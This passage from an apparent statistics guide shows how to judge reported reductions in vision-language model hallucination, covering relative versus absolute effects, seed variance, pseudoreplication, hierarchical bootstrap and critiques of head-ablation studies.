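| 5% → 3% | 2 (−0.7 to 4.7) | 40% (−21% to 70%) |
| 50% → 30% | 20 (13.4 to 26.6) | 40% (28% to 50%) |
| 50% → 48% | 2 (−4.9 to 8.9) | 4% (−11% to 17%) |

The 40% reduction is far less certain at the low baseline, because the percentage is calculated from 20 and 12 events instead of 200 and 120. But a fall of a given number of points, such as 2, has a narrower interval at the low baseline, because rates near zero vary less.

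The percentage also depends on which outcome is counted. A fall in hallucinated captions from 5% to 3% is a 40% reduction, but the same change raises clean captions from 95% to 97%, an increase of only 2.1%. Papers that report a large percentage nearly always divide by the smaller starting rate, which here is 5% rather than 95%.

Percentage reductions are still useful for comparing results across datasets. If an intervention prevents a fixed share of errors, its relative reduction should stay about the same from one dataset to another, while the absolute reduction will vary with the baseline error rate.

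### Averages of percentages

Papers often test an intervention on several models and report one average reduction. This can be the mean of the models' relative reductions or the relative reduction in their mean rate, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose one model's false-yes rate falls from 4% to 1%, and another's from 40% to 36%. The relative reductions are 75% and 10%, and their mean is 42.5%. The mean rate falls from 22% to 18.5%, a relative reduction of 15.9%.

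The mean of ratios gives both models equal weight, although the first had a tenth as many errors before the intervention. It is therefore sensitive to the model with the lowest baseline, whose percentage reduction is also the least certain. The ratio of means describes the change in the total number of errors. It is the better summary for most purposes, but it can hide the fact that an intervention works on only one model. Listing the rates for each model avoids this problem.

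A mean of per-image relative reductions usually can't be computed. Most captions in a typical test contain no hallucinated object under the baseline, so calculating their reduction would mean dividing by zero. Leaving these images out would remove every caption where the intervention introduced hallucination into a correct baseline, but keep every caption it cleared of hallucinated objects.

### Why a p-value isn't an effect size

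The p-value depends on both the size of the effect and the amount of data. The unpaired fall from 20 to 12 in 400 captions has a p-value of 0.15. With ten times as many images and the same rates, the fall is from 200 to 120 in 4,000 captions and the p-value is about 0.000005. The intervention is equally effective in both cases, but the larger sample gives stronger evidence of an effect.

With enough data, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. Kotawala gives the example of two language models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, whose accuracy differed by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of the text benchmark HellaSwag. The approximate McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test 0.054, while the bootstrap interval included zero. Whether the difference counts as significant depends on the choice of test, but it is small either way.

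Comparing two treatments' p-values against a baseline does not show whether one treatment works better than the other. Sandhu and colleagues' adapter lowered CHAIRs by 10.5 points (p = 0.0002), and the adapter with the controller lowered it by 14.0 points (p = 0.0001). They conclude that the controller reduces hallucination further, but both p-values are for comparisons with the baseline. The relevant comparison is between 26.5% with the adapter alone and 23.0% with the controller added. An unpaired interval for this 3.5-point fall runs from a fall of 9.5 points to a rise of 2.5. By Wang's rule of thumb, the paired interval would still include zero, although it could be narrower than the rule implies because two treatments with the same adapter may agree on more images than usual. A paired test between the two treatments would assess the controller's added effect using the existing captions.

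## What repeated seeds measure

Many papers give no interval over images and instead report the mean over three or five seeds with a "±". The meaning of the "±" depends on what the seed changed, and it often leaves out the largest source of uncertainty.

### What a seed can change

| What the seed changes | Example | What the spread over seeds describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled words | Captions drawn at random from the model's probabilities | Variation in the text for the same images |
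| Test images | 500 photographs drawn from COCO | Uncertainty over images |
| Noise on the image | VCD's noisy copy, or the corrupted run in activation patching | Dependence on one noise pattern |
| Training | Starting weights and order of examples | Differences between repeated trainings |
| Control group | Randomly chosen attention heads | Luck in the choice of control |

Two recent papers use seeds differently when choosing images for CHAIR. *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026) draws three sets of 500 COCO images, each with a different seed. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) draws one set of 500 with seed 42 and uses it for every method. A standard deviation over the three sets gives only a rough estimate of the sampling error of a 500-image score, because it is calculated from three numbers. Pooling the images and bootstrapping over them would give a better estimate.

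Changing the training seed doesn't always change every random part of training. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of a vision-language model, used seeds that changed the starting weights but not the order of the training examples. The paper acknowledges that its standard deviations, 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, are therefore a lower bound.

Training seeds also matter when an intervention needs no training but relies on a trained tool to find its target. A sparse autoencoder is one such tool. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds. With a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. A "bench feature"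 from one autoencoder may therefore have no counterpart in one trained with another seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the useful signal, and that the others have little effect individually. A study that steers one feature should still train several autoencoders and search for the feature again in each.

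### Why greedy decoding gives a spread near zero

Repeated greedy runs with the same weights and images show almost no spread, so a study has to measure its uncertainty over images separately.

*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of vision-language models on footage such as warehouse and traffic scenes, reports both kinds of uncertainty for Qwen3-VL-8B under greedy decoding:

| Task | Standard deviation over 3 seeds | 95% interval over test items |
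|---|---|---|
| Event verification | 0.31 points | ± 7.64 points |
| Questions about videos | 0.09 | ± 2.68 |
| Pointing at objects | 0.42 | ± 2.94 |
| Video captioning | 0.32 | ± 2.26 |
| Object tracking | 0.40 | ± 2.90 |

Dividing the second column by 1.96 gives the standard error over items, which is between 3.6 and 15 times the standard deviation over seeds. The paper warns against using the seed figures to judge whether two models differ.

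*Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) is less careful because it took small variation across five seeds as evidence of a robust evaluation, even though it ran POPE and other tests at a temperature of 0.02. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and 0.02 is close to greedy decoding. A model that normally answers "yes" 55% of the time and "no" 45% would answer "no" about once in 23,000 draws at that temperature, so the runs were bound to agree.

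The small differences that remain come from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a token's score. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this change can affect which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in four language models by running greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH500 was 0.8 to 1.6 points. On AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, it reached 9.2 points for a model that writes very long chains of reasoning. With 32-bit numbers, it was close to zero on both. Captions are much shorter, so rounding probably matters less for CHAIR,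 and less still for one-word answers. Running the baseline and the intervention on the same hardware with the same batch size is an easy way to avoid the problem.

### Five seeds, worked through

Suppose an intervention involves training a small adapter. Researchers train it with five seeds and test each version with greedy decoding on the same 500 images. The relative reductions in CHAIRs are 18%, 12%, 20%, 10% and 14%.

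The mean is 14.8% and the standard deviation is 4.1, in percentage points of relative reduction. The standard error of the mean is 4.1 / √5, or 1.9. The 95% interval is

$$14.8\pm2.776\times1.85,$$

which runs from 9.7% to 19.9%. The factor of 2.776 comes from the t-distribution for five values. It replaces the usual 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 11.9.

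If the paper prints "14.8 ± 4.1" without explaining the sign, readers can reach three different intervals for the mean:

| The reader takes 4.1 to be | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|
| The standard deviation (correct) | 9.7% to 19.9% |
| The standard error | 6.8% to 22.8% |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 10.7% to 18.9% |

Someone who plans to train one adapter and use it needs a prediction interval for a single new run, which none of the above provides. This interval extends 2.776 × 4.15 × √(1 + 1/5) on either side of the mean, from about 2% to 27%.

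The ± sign in published tables can be confusing. *HALC* (2024), which introduced a decoding method, reports a greedy CHAIRs of 20.80 ± 0.08 for LLaVA-1.5. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) reports 20.40 ± 2.80 for the same model, also labelled greedy. The means nearly agree, but the second spread is 35 times the first. Drawing a new set of 500 images for each seed would give a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, while rerunning the same images would give about zero.

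The ± values for CHAIRs in *HALC* are probably variances over three runs, although the paper describes them as standard deviations over five runs of 500 images. With 500 captions, every score is a multiple of 0.2 points, so the smallest nonzero standard deviation over five runs is 0.08. But the table lists 17.80 ± 0.03 for one entry of the new method. Three runs scoring 17.6, 17.8 and 18.0 would have that mean and a variance of 0.027. Nearly all the CHAIRs entries in the table match, to two decimals, the mean and variance of three possible scores. If they are variances, the standard deviation for greedy LLaVA-1.5 is 0.28 points, not 0.08.

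*HALC* also cites its method's low standard deviations as evidence of robustness. But the method's standard deviation is the same as greedy decoding's on LLaVA-1.5 (± 0.08) and higher on mPLUG-Owl2 (± 4.30 against ± 0.35).

### Splitting the variance

The five-seed interval does not include variation from the choice of images. All five adapters described the same 500 photographs, so if these happened to favor the intervention, the results for every seed would be inflated.

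*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, separates such effects by training seed and game map. The same model works with images in place of maps. The average result over $S$ seeds and $n$ images has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{image}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{image}}}{Sn}.$$

The seed term covers differences in how good the adapters are overall. The image term covers differences between photographs in how much the intervention helps, whatever the seed. The interaction covers photographs that one adapter gets right and another gets wrong. The image term doesn't contain $S$, so more seeds can't reduce it.

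*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an entry in a competition on visual hallucination, illustrates the distinction. The submitted model made 35 errors on 1,000 test items. Nine more models, trained with other seeds and different amounts of data, all failed on 18 of those 35 items, which makes these 18 hard for every seed. A different seed can remove the other 17 errors, so they belong to the interaction.

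If the baseline CHAIRs in the five-seed example is 50% and a quarter of the image pairs are discordant, the paired formula for one adapter gives a standard error over images of 2.2 percentage points, or 4.4% in relative terms. That is more than twice the 1.9% standard error over seeds.

Averaging over five adapters reduces this error only as far as the adapters change different captions. If half of the variance between images is common to all seeds and half is interaction, the standard errors of the mean relative reduction are:

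| Seeds | Images | Calculated from seeds alone | With the images included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 500 | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Testing on ten times as many images cuts the standard error by more than half, while training ten times as many adapters barely reduces it. With five seeds and 500 images, the 95% interval is roughly 8% to 22%, wider than the 9.7% to 19.9% calculated from the seeds. The even split is an assumption, but researchers can estimate the actual split if they store the result for every seed and image.

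An interval over images alone can also be too narrow if the claim is about a training method. Wang compared pairs of language models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, statistically significant differences within pairs occurred more often than chance would predict. These differences were real, but the seed caused them. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a claim about one trained model from a claim about the procedure that produced it. An intervention that scales chosen attention heads under greedy decoding involves no training, so an interval over images is enough for a claim about that model and those heads.

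If the captions are sampled, each seed and image can have several captions, and the variance has a fourth term for the random choice of words. Averaging over more captions per image reduces this term. The extra captions are often worth the compute, since Wang found that at ordinary temperatures the noise from sampling usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, averaging over many answers lowered the smallest detectable difference between two models from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

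Wang also recommends estimating this noise from the variation on each question rather than from the totals of a few runs. In an example with 100 questions and five runs, using the totals made the variance of the estimate about 500 times larger. The per-question method doesn't work for training seeds, because one seed can shift the results on many questions together.

### How much seeds matter in practice

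The best-known measurements predate current models. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time, using 200 seeds for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples.

Newer studies disagree about which source is larger, mainly because they differ in what they train and how many items they test:

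- For sampled answers, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each on three mathematics tests. The standard deviation was 5 to 15 points, and the problem was worst on the tests with only 30 and 40 questions.
- For training an adapter, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) kept the data, the test and greedy decoding the same. Repeated trainings varied about twice as much as the usual error bar for the choice of test items would suggest.
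- For training a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned numbers that stands in for prompt text, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) used a vision-language model to detect objects. Over three seeds, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score and ranged from 12% to 43% across eight datasets. One of the highest values came from the largest test set, so a small number of test images can't be the whole explanation.

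A single seed can also produce an apparent trend. In the *HALDETECT* experiments, the error rate with seed 42 fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew. With three new seeds, the average error rate stayed at about 4% for every training set size.

In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of language models that train on their own answers, one method helped or hurt depending on the seed. On the same 175 problems, the method fixed 20 wrong answers and broke 11 correct ones with the first seed. It fixed 19 and broke 29 with the second, and fixed 18 and broke 24 with the third. The paper reports all three results instead of a pooled p-value, which is sensible with so few seeds.

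### P-values from a few seeds

A sign-flip test can use seeds as its units instead of images. Each seed gives one difference between baseline and intervention, and the test compares the observed mean with the means under every combination of plus and minus signs. With $S$ seeds there are $2^S$ combinations. As *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) points out, reversing all the signs gives an equally large mean in the other direction, so the two-sided p-value can't be smaller than

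$$\frac{2}{2^S}.$$

| Seeds | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |

All five reductions in the example are positive, so the p-value is 0.0625. It would be the same if each reduction were 90%. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, also cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 with five seeds. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) therefore treats agreement among its five seeds only as a check on consistency.

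*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends claiming an improvement only if a bootstrap interval excludes zero and a sign-flip test over the runs gives a p-value below 0.05. The paper presents this rule as deliberately strict. With five or fewer runs, no improvement can meet it, however large the effect.

A t-test on the same five reductions gives a p-value of 0.0013. This smaller value depends on results being normally distributed across seeds, which five numbers can't confirm. Both tests also treat the 500 images as fixed, so a small p-value from either one supports the claim that the intervention would reduce hallucination on these images with new seeds, but doesn't establish that it would work on other images.

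### Counting the same images five times

Some studies try to compensate for having few seeds by treating each seed-image pair as a separate observation, so that five seeds and 500 images appear to give 2,500 observations. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this mistake pseudoreplication, counting dependent observations as if they were independent.

The mistake is easiest to see with greedy decoding. In the earlier example, with 12 captions fixed and 4 broken, the exact McNemar p-value was 0.077. If the intervention involves no training, all five seeds produce the same captions. Adding up the five runs gives 60 fixed and 20 broken, and the p-value drops to about 0.00001, although the four extra runs added no new information.

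With trained adapters, repeated seeds add some information, but less than their number suggests. In the five-seed example, treating the 2,500 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 2.0%, compared with 3.6% when the calculation accounts for shared seeds and images.

*Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) describes a real cautionary case with 90 pairs of results for each base model. Many of the pairs came from the same trained runs, so the count overstated the independent evidence about tenfold. The average difference was the same with the proper count, but it was significant only when all 90 pairs were treated as independent.

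Repeated runs can share a seed as well as test items. *The MultiBERTs* released 25 versions of the language model BERT, each trained from scratch with its own seed. Training each version further with five more seeds gives 125 runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses only one of the five runs from each version, because runs that start from the same version aren't independent.

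A sign-flip test over images avoids inflating the sample size if it keeps all the results for one image together. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, has 60 test items with three seeds each. Its test swaps the labels of all three results for an item together, so it has 60 units instead of 180. This is the right approach if the seeds only affect sampled answers. If they affect training, the result applies only to the three trained models.

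### A bootstrap over seeds and images

To include both sources of uncertainty, researchers can resample seeds and images together. Sellam and colleagues call their version of this hierarchical bootstrap the Multi-Bootstrap and provide code for it. For the five adapters it works as follows:

1. For every seed and image, store the hallucination counts of the baseline and the intervention.
2. Draw five seeds with replacement.
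3. Draw 500 images with replacement, once, and use them for all five drawn seeds and for both models.
4. Compute the relative reduction for each drawn seed and average the five.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

In step 3, drawing new images for each seed would treat the five adapters as if they had been tested on different images. The errors from the images would then partly cancel out, making the interval too narrow. Separate draws are correct only if each seed was tested on its own images.

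If each adapter has several sampled captions per image, Sellam and colleagues' procedure would average over them within each draw. If the baseline also has training seeds that correspond to the intervention's, the program should draw the matching seeds in pairs.

Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, using 25 seeds for each and a bias score calculated from 60 occupations. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132. Researchers who resampled only the seeds would have reported strong evidence for a difference that might not appear with another 60 occupations.

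The method still needs a reasonable number of seeds. The bootstrap underestimates the standard error over seeds by about 11% with five seeds and about 18% with three, and its percentiles don't include the t-distribution's correction for small samples. Resampling the five reductions alone gives an interval of about 11.5% to 18%, compared with 9.7% to 19.9% from the t-distribution. A paper with so few seeds should also list the result for each one.

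## Judging reductions reported by interpretability studies

Papers that change a model's internals usually claim both that certain components are involved in hallucination and that changing them makes the model hallucinate less. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a very small p-value for the choice of an attention head is not evidence of how much the hallucination rate fell, or why.

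Two papers from 2026 are worth examining in full. Sandhu and colleagues altered 32 attention heads in one model and scored its captions. Liu and colleagues weakened selected components in five models and scored their yes-or-no answers.

### Thirty-two attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B

Sandhu and colleagues chose their heads on 200 screening images and tested the result on 400 others, so chance features of the test images couldn't influence the choice. The 32 heads are spread over 19 of the model's 32 layers. To train the adapter, the researchers paired a human COCO caption, as the preferred answer, with one of the model's hallucinated captions. These human captions are short, and they acknowledge that this pushes the adapter towards short captions.

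The fall in CHAIRs from 37.0% to 23.0% is well supported, with a paired interval of 9.0 to 19.0 points and the lowest p-value the test could produce. The cause is less certain, because captions also shrank from 61.1 words to 29.6 and object recall fell from 78% to 70%.

To check whether caption length explains the result, the researchers repeated the comparison with three token limits:

| Token limit | Baseline words | Baseline CHAIRs | Baseline CHAIRi | Treated words | Treated CHAIRs | Treated CHAIRi |
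|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 28.0% | 10.7% | 27.9 | 21.5% | 9.1% |
| 80 | 60.8 | 36.5% | 13.8% | 29.6 | 23.0% | 9.6% |
| 128 | 84.2 | 51.3% | 17.9% | 43.7 | 21.5% | 9.2% |

The relative reduction in CHAIRs grows from 23% at a 64-token limit to 58% at 128. Nearly all of this growth comes from the baseline, which hallucinates more in longer captions, so the choice of limit largely determines the reported percentage. The paper concludes that shorter captions can't explain the entire reduction, but the table doesn't establish this, because the treated captions are only about half as long as the baseline's at every limit.

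The table also explains why the baseline's CHAIRs is 37.0% in the main comparison when other papers measured 47% to 49%. The main comparison almost certainly used a limit of about 80 tokens, since the treated model's results are identical to those in the 80-token row and the baseline's captions are about as long. With a limit of 128 tokens, the baseline's CHAIRs is 51.3%, much closer to the other papers' figures.

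Cutting the baseline's captions off after 64 tokens, without changing any head, lowers CHAIRs from 37.0% to 28.0% and CHAIRi from 15.6% to 10.7%. These are drops of 9.0 and 4.9 points, compared with 14.0 and 6.0 for the full method. The shortened captions are still 20 words longer than the treated model's. The paper doesn't report the shortened captions' object recall, which is needed to choose between the two methods. If it is above 70%, stopping early achieves most of the reduction while losing less coverage.

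The closest match in length is between the treated model at 128 tokens (43.7 words) and the baseline at 64 tokens (49.5 words). CHAIRs is 21.5% for the treated model and 28.0% for the baseline. If the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of the baseline alone, the 95% interval for this 6.5-point difference runs from about 2 to 11 points. For CHAIRi, the treated model's 9.2% lies inside the baseline's interval of 8.6% to 12.7%. Some reduction in CHAIRs therefore probably remains at similar lengths, but it is less than half the headline figure.

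Even this comparison may overstate the treatment's benefit. Raising the limit from 64 to 128 tokens added 16 words to the average treated caption without raising the treated model's CHAIRs, whereas the baseline's extra text raised its CHAIRs by 23 points. The treated model may have used the extra words to repeat objects it had already named, but the paper doesn't examine the added text.

The rows are also inconsistent. With the adapter alone, CHAIRs was 22.3% at 64 tokens, 26.5% at 80 and 22.3% at 128. If decoding was greedy throughout, as it was for the baseline, each 80-token caption is the beginning of the corresponding 128-token caption, so any object hallucinated in the first is also in the second. CHAIRs therefore could not fall between 80 and 128 tokens with the same adapter and scoring program. Some rows probably come from a different adapter, setting or version of the code.

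### The random-head control

Any adapter trained on short, correct captions might reduce hallucination, wherever it sits in the model. To test this, Sandhu and colleagues trained a second adapter on 32 heads chosen at random from outside the selected set, with the same number of heads in each layer and the same training pairs and settings. On a separate set of 200 images, the selected-head adapter had a CHAIRs of 10.0%, while the random-head adapter had 40.0%, no better than the baseline.

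This is a good control because the two adapters differ only in which heads they change. It supports the claim that this kind of training has an unusually large effect when applied to the selected heads. But the paper doesn't report caption lengths for this test, so the effect could be on caption length. The researchers acknowledge that the control doesn't show that the model uses the image better.

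The size of the effect is harder to accept. The adapter's relative reduction is 75% on these 200 images but only 28% on the main set, where CHAIRs fell from 37.0% to 26.5%. The adapter's scores on the two sets, 10.0% and 26.5%, differ by 16.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the choice of images is very unlikely to explain the gap. A retrained adapter, a different token limit or a change in scoring could each explain it.

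If the researchers retrained the adapter, the results of two training runs differed by more than the adapter's whole effect on the main set (10.5 points). The paper doesn't mention repeating the training with different seeds, so readers can't tell whether this happened. Its intervals over images apply to the particular adapter tested and don't include variation between training runs.

One random set is also a very small sample for comparison. The smallest p-value a researcher can get by ranking the selected heads among $w$ random sets is $1/(w+1)$, which is 0.5 for one set and 0.05 for 19. Training 19 more adapters may take too much compute, but even four or five would give some idea of how much results vary between random sets.

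Using only the top 16 heads gave almost the same scores as using all 32. Changing the controller's attention threshold from 0.04 to 0.12 moved CHAIRs only between 24% and 26%, so the result doesn't depend on a finely tuned threshold.

### How Liu and colleagues chose their components

Liu and colleagues divided each layer into two components, its attention and its MLP, the part that processes each position separately. A model with 36 layers, such as Qwen3-VL-8B, therefore has 72 components. The researchers measured every component's indirect effect by activation patching on 1,000 questions from POPE's adversarial set. They then compared the effects for hallucinated and correct answers with Welch's t-test:

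$$t=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}},$$

where $\bar x$, $s$ and $n$ are the mean, standard deviation and number of answers in each group. Welch's version doesn't assume that the two groups have the same spread.

With 72 tests at the 5% level, about 3.6 components would pass by chance if none had any connection with hallucination. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

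$$p_{(k)}\le0.05\,\frac{k}{m}.$$

It accepts the first $k$ components and limits the expected share of false discoveries among them to 5%. The Holm procedure described earlier is stricter, because it limits the chance of even one false discovery. The milder rule is reasonable for a first screening. It allows for about one false discovery among the 26 components that Liu and colleagues accepted in Qwen3-VL-8B.

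A component also needed an absolute Cohen's $d$ above 0.3. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, so unlike a p-value, it doesn't shrink as the number of answers grows. This was the stricter of the two rules, because with about 130 hallucinated and 870 correct answers, a $d$ of 0.3 already has a p-value near 0.001.

Components with a larger effect on correct answers formed the "grounding pathway", and those with a larger effect on hallucinated answers formed the "hallucination pathway", which had between 6 and 30 components per model.

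These statistics support a difference in how the components behave when the model is wrong, but they don't establish that weakening the components helps. Some of the smallest p-values in the paper (below 0.001 in every model) are for another finding, that the grounding components favour the correct answer when the model is right and the wrong one when it hallucinates. Much of this finding follows from the method, because patching restores a component to its state in the intact run, and when the model hallucinates, the intact run favours the wrong answer. Restoring any component that carries the model's decision will tend to favour the wrong answer too. The paper gives nearly the same explanation.

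### The reductions in counts

Liu and colleagues report no significance test or confidence interval for the final reductions, but their appendix contains enough information to work out the counts. The hallucination rate is a false-yes rate, so its denominator is the number of questions about absent objects, which is half of the total. Without the individual answers, we can only calculate a range for the exact McNemar p-value. The p-value is lowest if the intervention caused no new false yeses, and highest if it removed all the original ones and those that remain are new.

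| Model | Absent-object questions | False yeses | Relative reduction | Possible McNemar p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 250 | 46 → 11 | 76% | Below 0.0001 |
| InternVL3-8B | 250 | 39 → 14 | 64% | Below 0.001 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 250 | 21 → 10 | 52% | 0.001 to 0.07 |
| InternVL3-14B | 200 | 31 → 18 | 42% | 0.0002 to 0.09 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 200 | 10 → 6 | 40% | 0.13 to 0.45 |

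The reductions for Llama-3.2 and InternVL3-8B are too large to be plausibly due to chance, even if related questions about the same image make the true p-values somewhat higher. LLaVA's 40% reduction is a drop from 5.0% to 3.0%, or four answers. It isn't significant even in the best case, and an unpaired interval runs from a 78% reduction to a 62% increase. On POPE's popular set, LLaVA's reduction is also 40%, from 5 false "yes" answers to 3.

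The paper presents LLaVA's result as evidence of a compact core of components that drive hallucination. Weakening all 30 components in its hallucination pathway lowered accuracy by 9 points, so the researchers tried smaller numbers, starting with the strongest. The false yeses among 200 questions were:

| Components weakened | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
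| False yeses | 10 | 13 | 13 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Weakening the three or five strongest components gave slightly more false "yes" answers than the baseline. The counts are so low that the increases and decreases may all be noise, but they are still poor evidence for a core group of components.

### Choosing settings on separate data

An intervention usually has settings, such as its strength or the number of components. If researchers try many settings and report the best one's result on the questions used to choose it, the reported reduction will be too large on average. Suppose 20 settings all leave a 10% false-yes rate unchanged, and each is tested on its own 200 questions. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will be around 6%, an apparent reduction of 40%. When all settings are tested on the same questions, their results are correlated, so the bias is smaller but doesn't disappear.

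Liu and colleagues chose the settings on 100 of their 500 questions and state that all reported results come from the other 400. One of their comparison methods, which removes the average difference between hallucinated and correct answers from each component's activations, illustrates why this matters. With settings chosen on the 100 questions, it didn't reduce hallucination on the 400 in any of the three models tested.

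The main results may not follow this rule for every model, though. Only 200 of the 400 questions would be about absent objects, and Llama-3.2's baseline rate of 18.4% isn't a whole number of answers out of 200, but it is exactly 46 out of 250. The appendix gives the model's baseline rates for the two parts separately, and these come to 33 false yeses in the 400 questions and 13 in the 100, or 46 in total. The counts also add up for Qwen3-VL-8B (15 + 6 = 21) and InternVL3-8B (29 + 10 = 39). For these three models, the published figures probably include the questions used to choose the settings.

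This problem has a limited effect here. Even if the intervention removed every false yes answer from the 100 questions, the reduction in false yes answers on the other 400 would be at least 67% for Llama-3.2, 52% for InternVL3-8B and 33% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Separate questions can still share images. POPE has only 500 photographs, so the researchers probably also used most of those in the final test to select the components. Splitting the data by image would avoid this overlap.

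### What the small loss of accuracy hides

Liu and colleagues report that accuracy fell by at most 2 points. This is true, but accuracy can stay the same when a model swaps one kind of error for the other. The published rates imply the following changes in recall on the "yes" questions and in sensitivity:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 84.8% → 84.6% | 88.0% → 73.6% | 2.08 → 2.34 |
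| InternVL3-8B | 88.4% → 86.4% | 92.4% → 78.4% | 2.44 → 2.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.2% → 87.2% | 84.8% → 78.4% | 2.41 → 2.54 |
| InternVL3-14B | 88.0% → 87.8% | 91.5% → 84.5% | 2.39 → 2.36 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 88.5% → 88.5% | 82.0% → 80.0% | 2.56 → 2.72 |

Llama-3.2 gave 35 fewer false yeses but missed 36 more objects that were present. Its stronger tendency to answer "no" would alone have lowered the false-yes rate from 18.4% to about 5.8%, close to the measured 4.4%. Sensitivity rose a little in three models and fell a little in two, and none of these changes is large for so few questions.

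The paper argues that its two pathways don't reflect a shared yes-bias. When the researchers switched off the grounding components instead, accuracy fell to chance in all five models. Some models always said "no", while InternVL3-8B seemed to guess. This is good evidence that the two groups of components do different things, but the experiment doesn't test whether weakening the hallucination pathway mainly makes the model say "no" more often. Matching the baseline on recall, as described earlier, would test that directly.

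The AMBER results do not settle the matter either, because the test used only questions whose correct answer is "no". A model that answers "no" more often will do better on them whatever the image shows. However, the results varied across models and question types. Errors about relations between objects fell by 36% to 47% in three models and by 6% in LLaVA, and rose by 1 point in InternVL3-14B. Errors about attributes hardly changed in three of the five models. A simple shift towards "no" should have helped more evenly, so the intervention may also do something more specific.

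The study establishes that a few components strongly and repeatably influence whether several quite different models answer "yes" or "no" about absent objects. This finding about the models' internals isn't yet evidence of better perception.

### What a random control needs to match

As a control, Liu and colleagues also weakened the same number of randomly chosen components by the same factor, and averaged the results over five random draws. The false-yes rate rose by 7.2 points in Llama-3.2, 1.1 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.7 in InternVL3-8B, an average of 3.0 points. Weakening the components they had selected lowered the rate by 14.0, 4.4 and 10.0 points, respectively, so the choice of components clearly matters for these three models. They didn't run the control on LLaVA, whose reduction of 2.0 points is smaller than the average shift in the random control.

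The paper gives only the average of the five draws, not how much they varied. A random draw can also include grounding components, which make up more than a third of all components in InternVL3-8B, so the control is more likely to do harm. A fairer test would draw from components at similar depths that are in neither pathway.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran a more complete set of controls. They scored each attention head in LLaVA-1.5-7B by switching it off and subtracting the fall in the probability of correct object words from the fall for hallucinated words. They then retrained the 30 highest-scoring heads with a penalty on attention to text, and CHAIRs fell from 51.8% to 35.0%. It was 54.4% after retraining 30 random heads and 56.3% after retraining the whole model. The comparison with the whole model,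 which Sandhu and colleagues list as future work, makes it unlikely that the training data alone caused the improvement.

They also compared two ways of ranking heads, which is a harder test than comparing with random heads. In their second method, which blocks attention to text in 20 heads during decoding, CHAIRs was 29.6% with the ranking above and 41.8% when they ranked heads only by their effect on hallucinated words. Subtracting the effect on correct words therefore seems important.

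A random control can be too weak a comparison. In *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split the image features of LLaVA-1.5 into about 65,000 "neurons". Setting the neurons most specific to an image to zero lowered POPE accuracy from 84.6% to 63.1%, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 84.3%. But the random neurons came from outside the 20 most active ones, and in a sparse autoencoder most neurons are already at zero for any given image, so zeroing them changes nothing. A proper control would use random neurons about as active as the image-specific ones.

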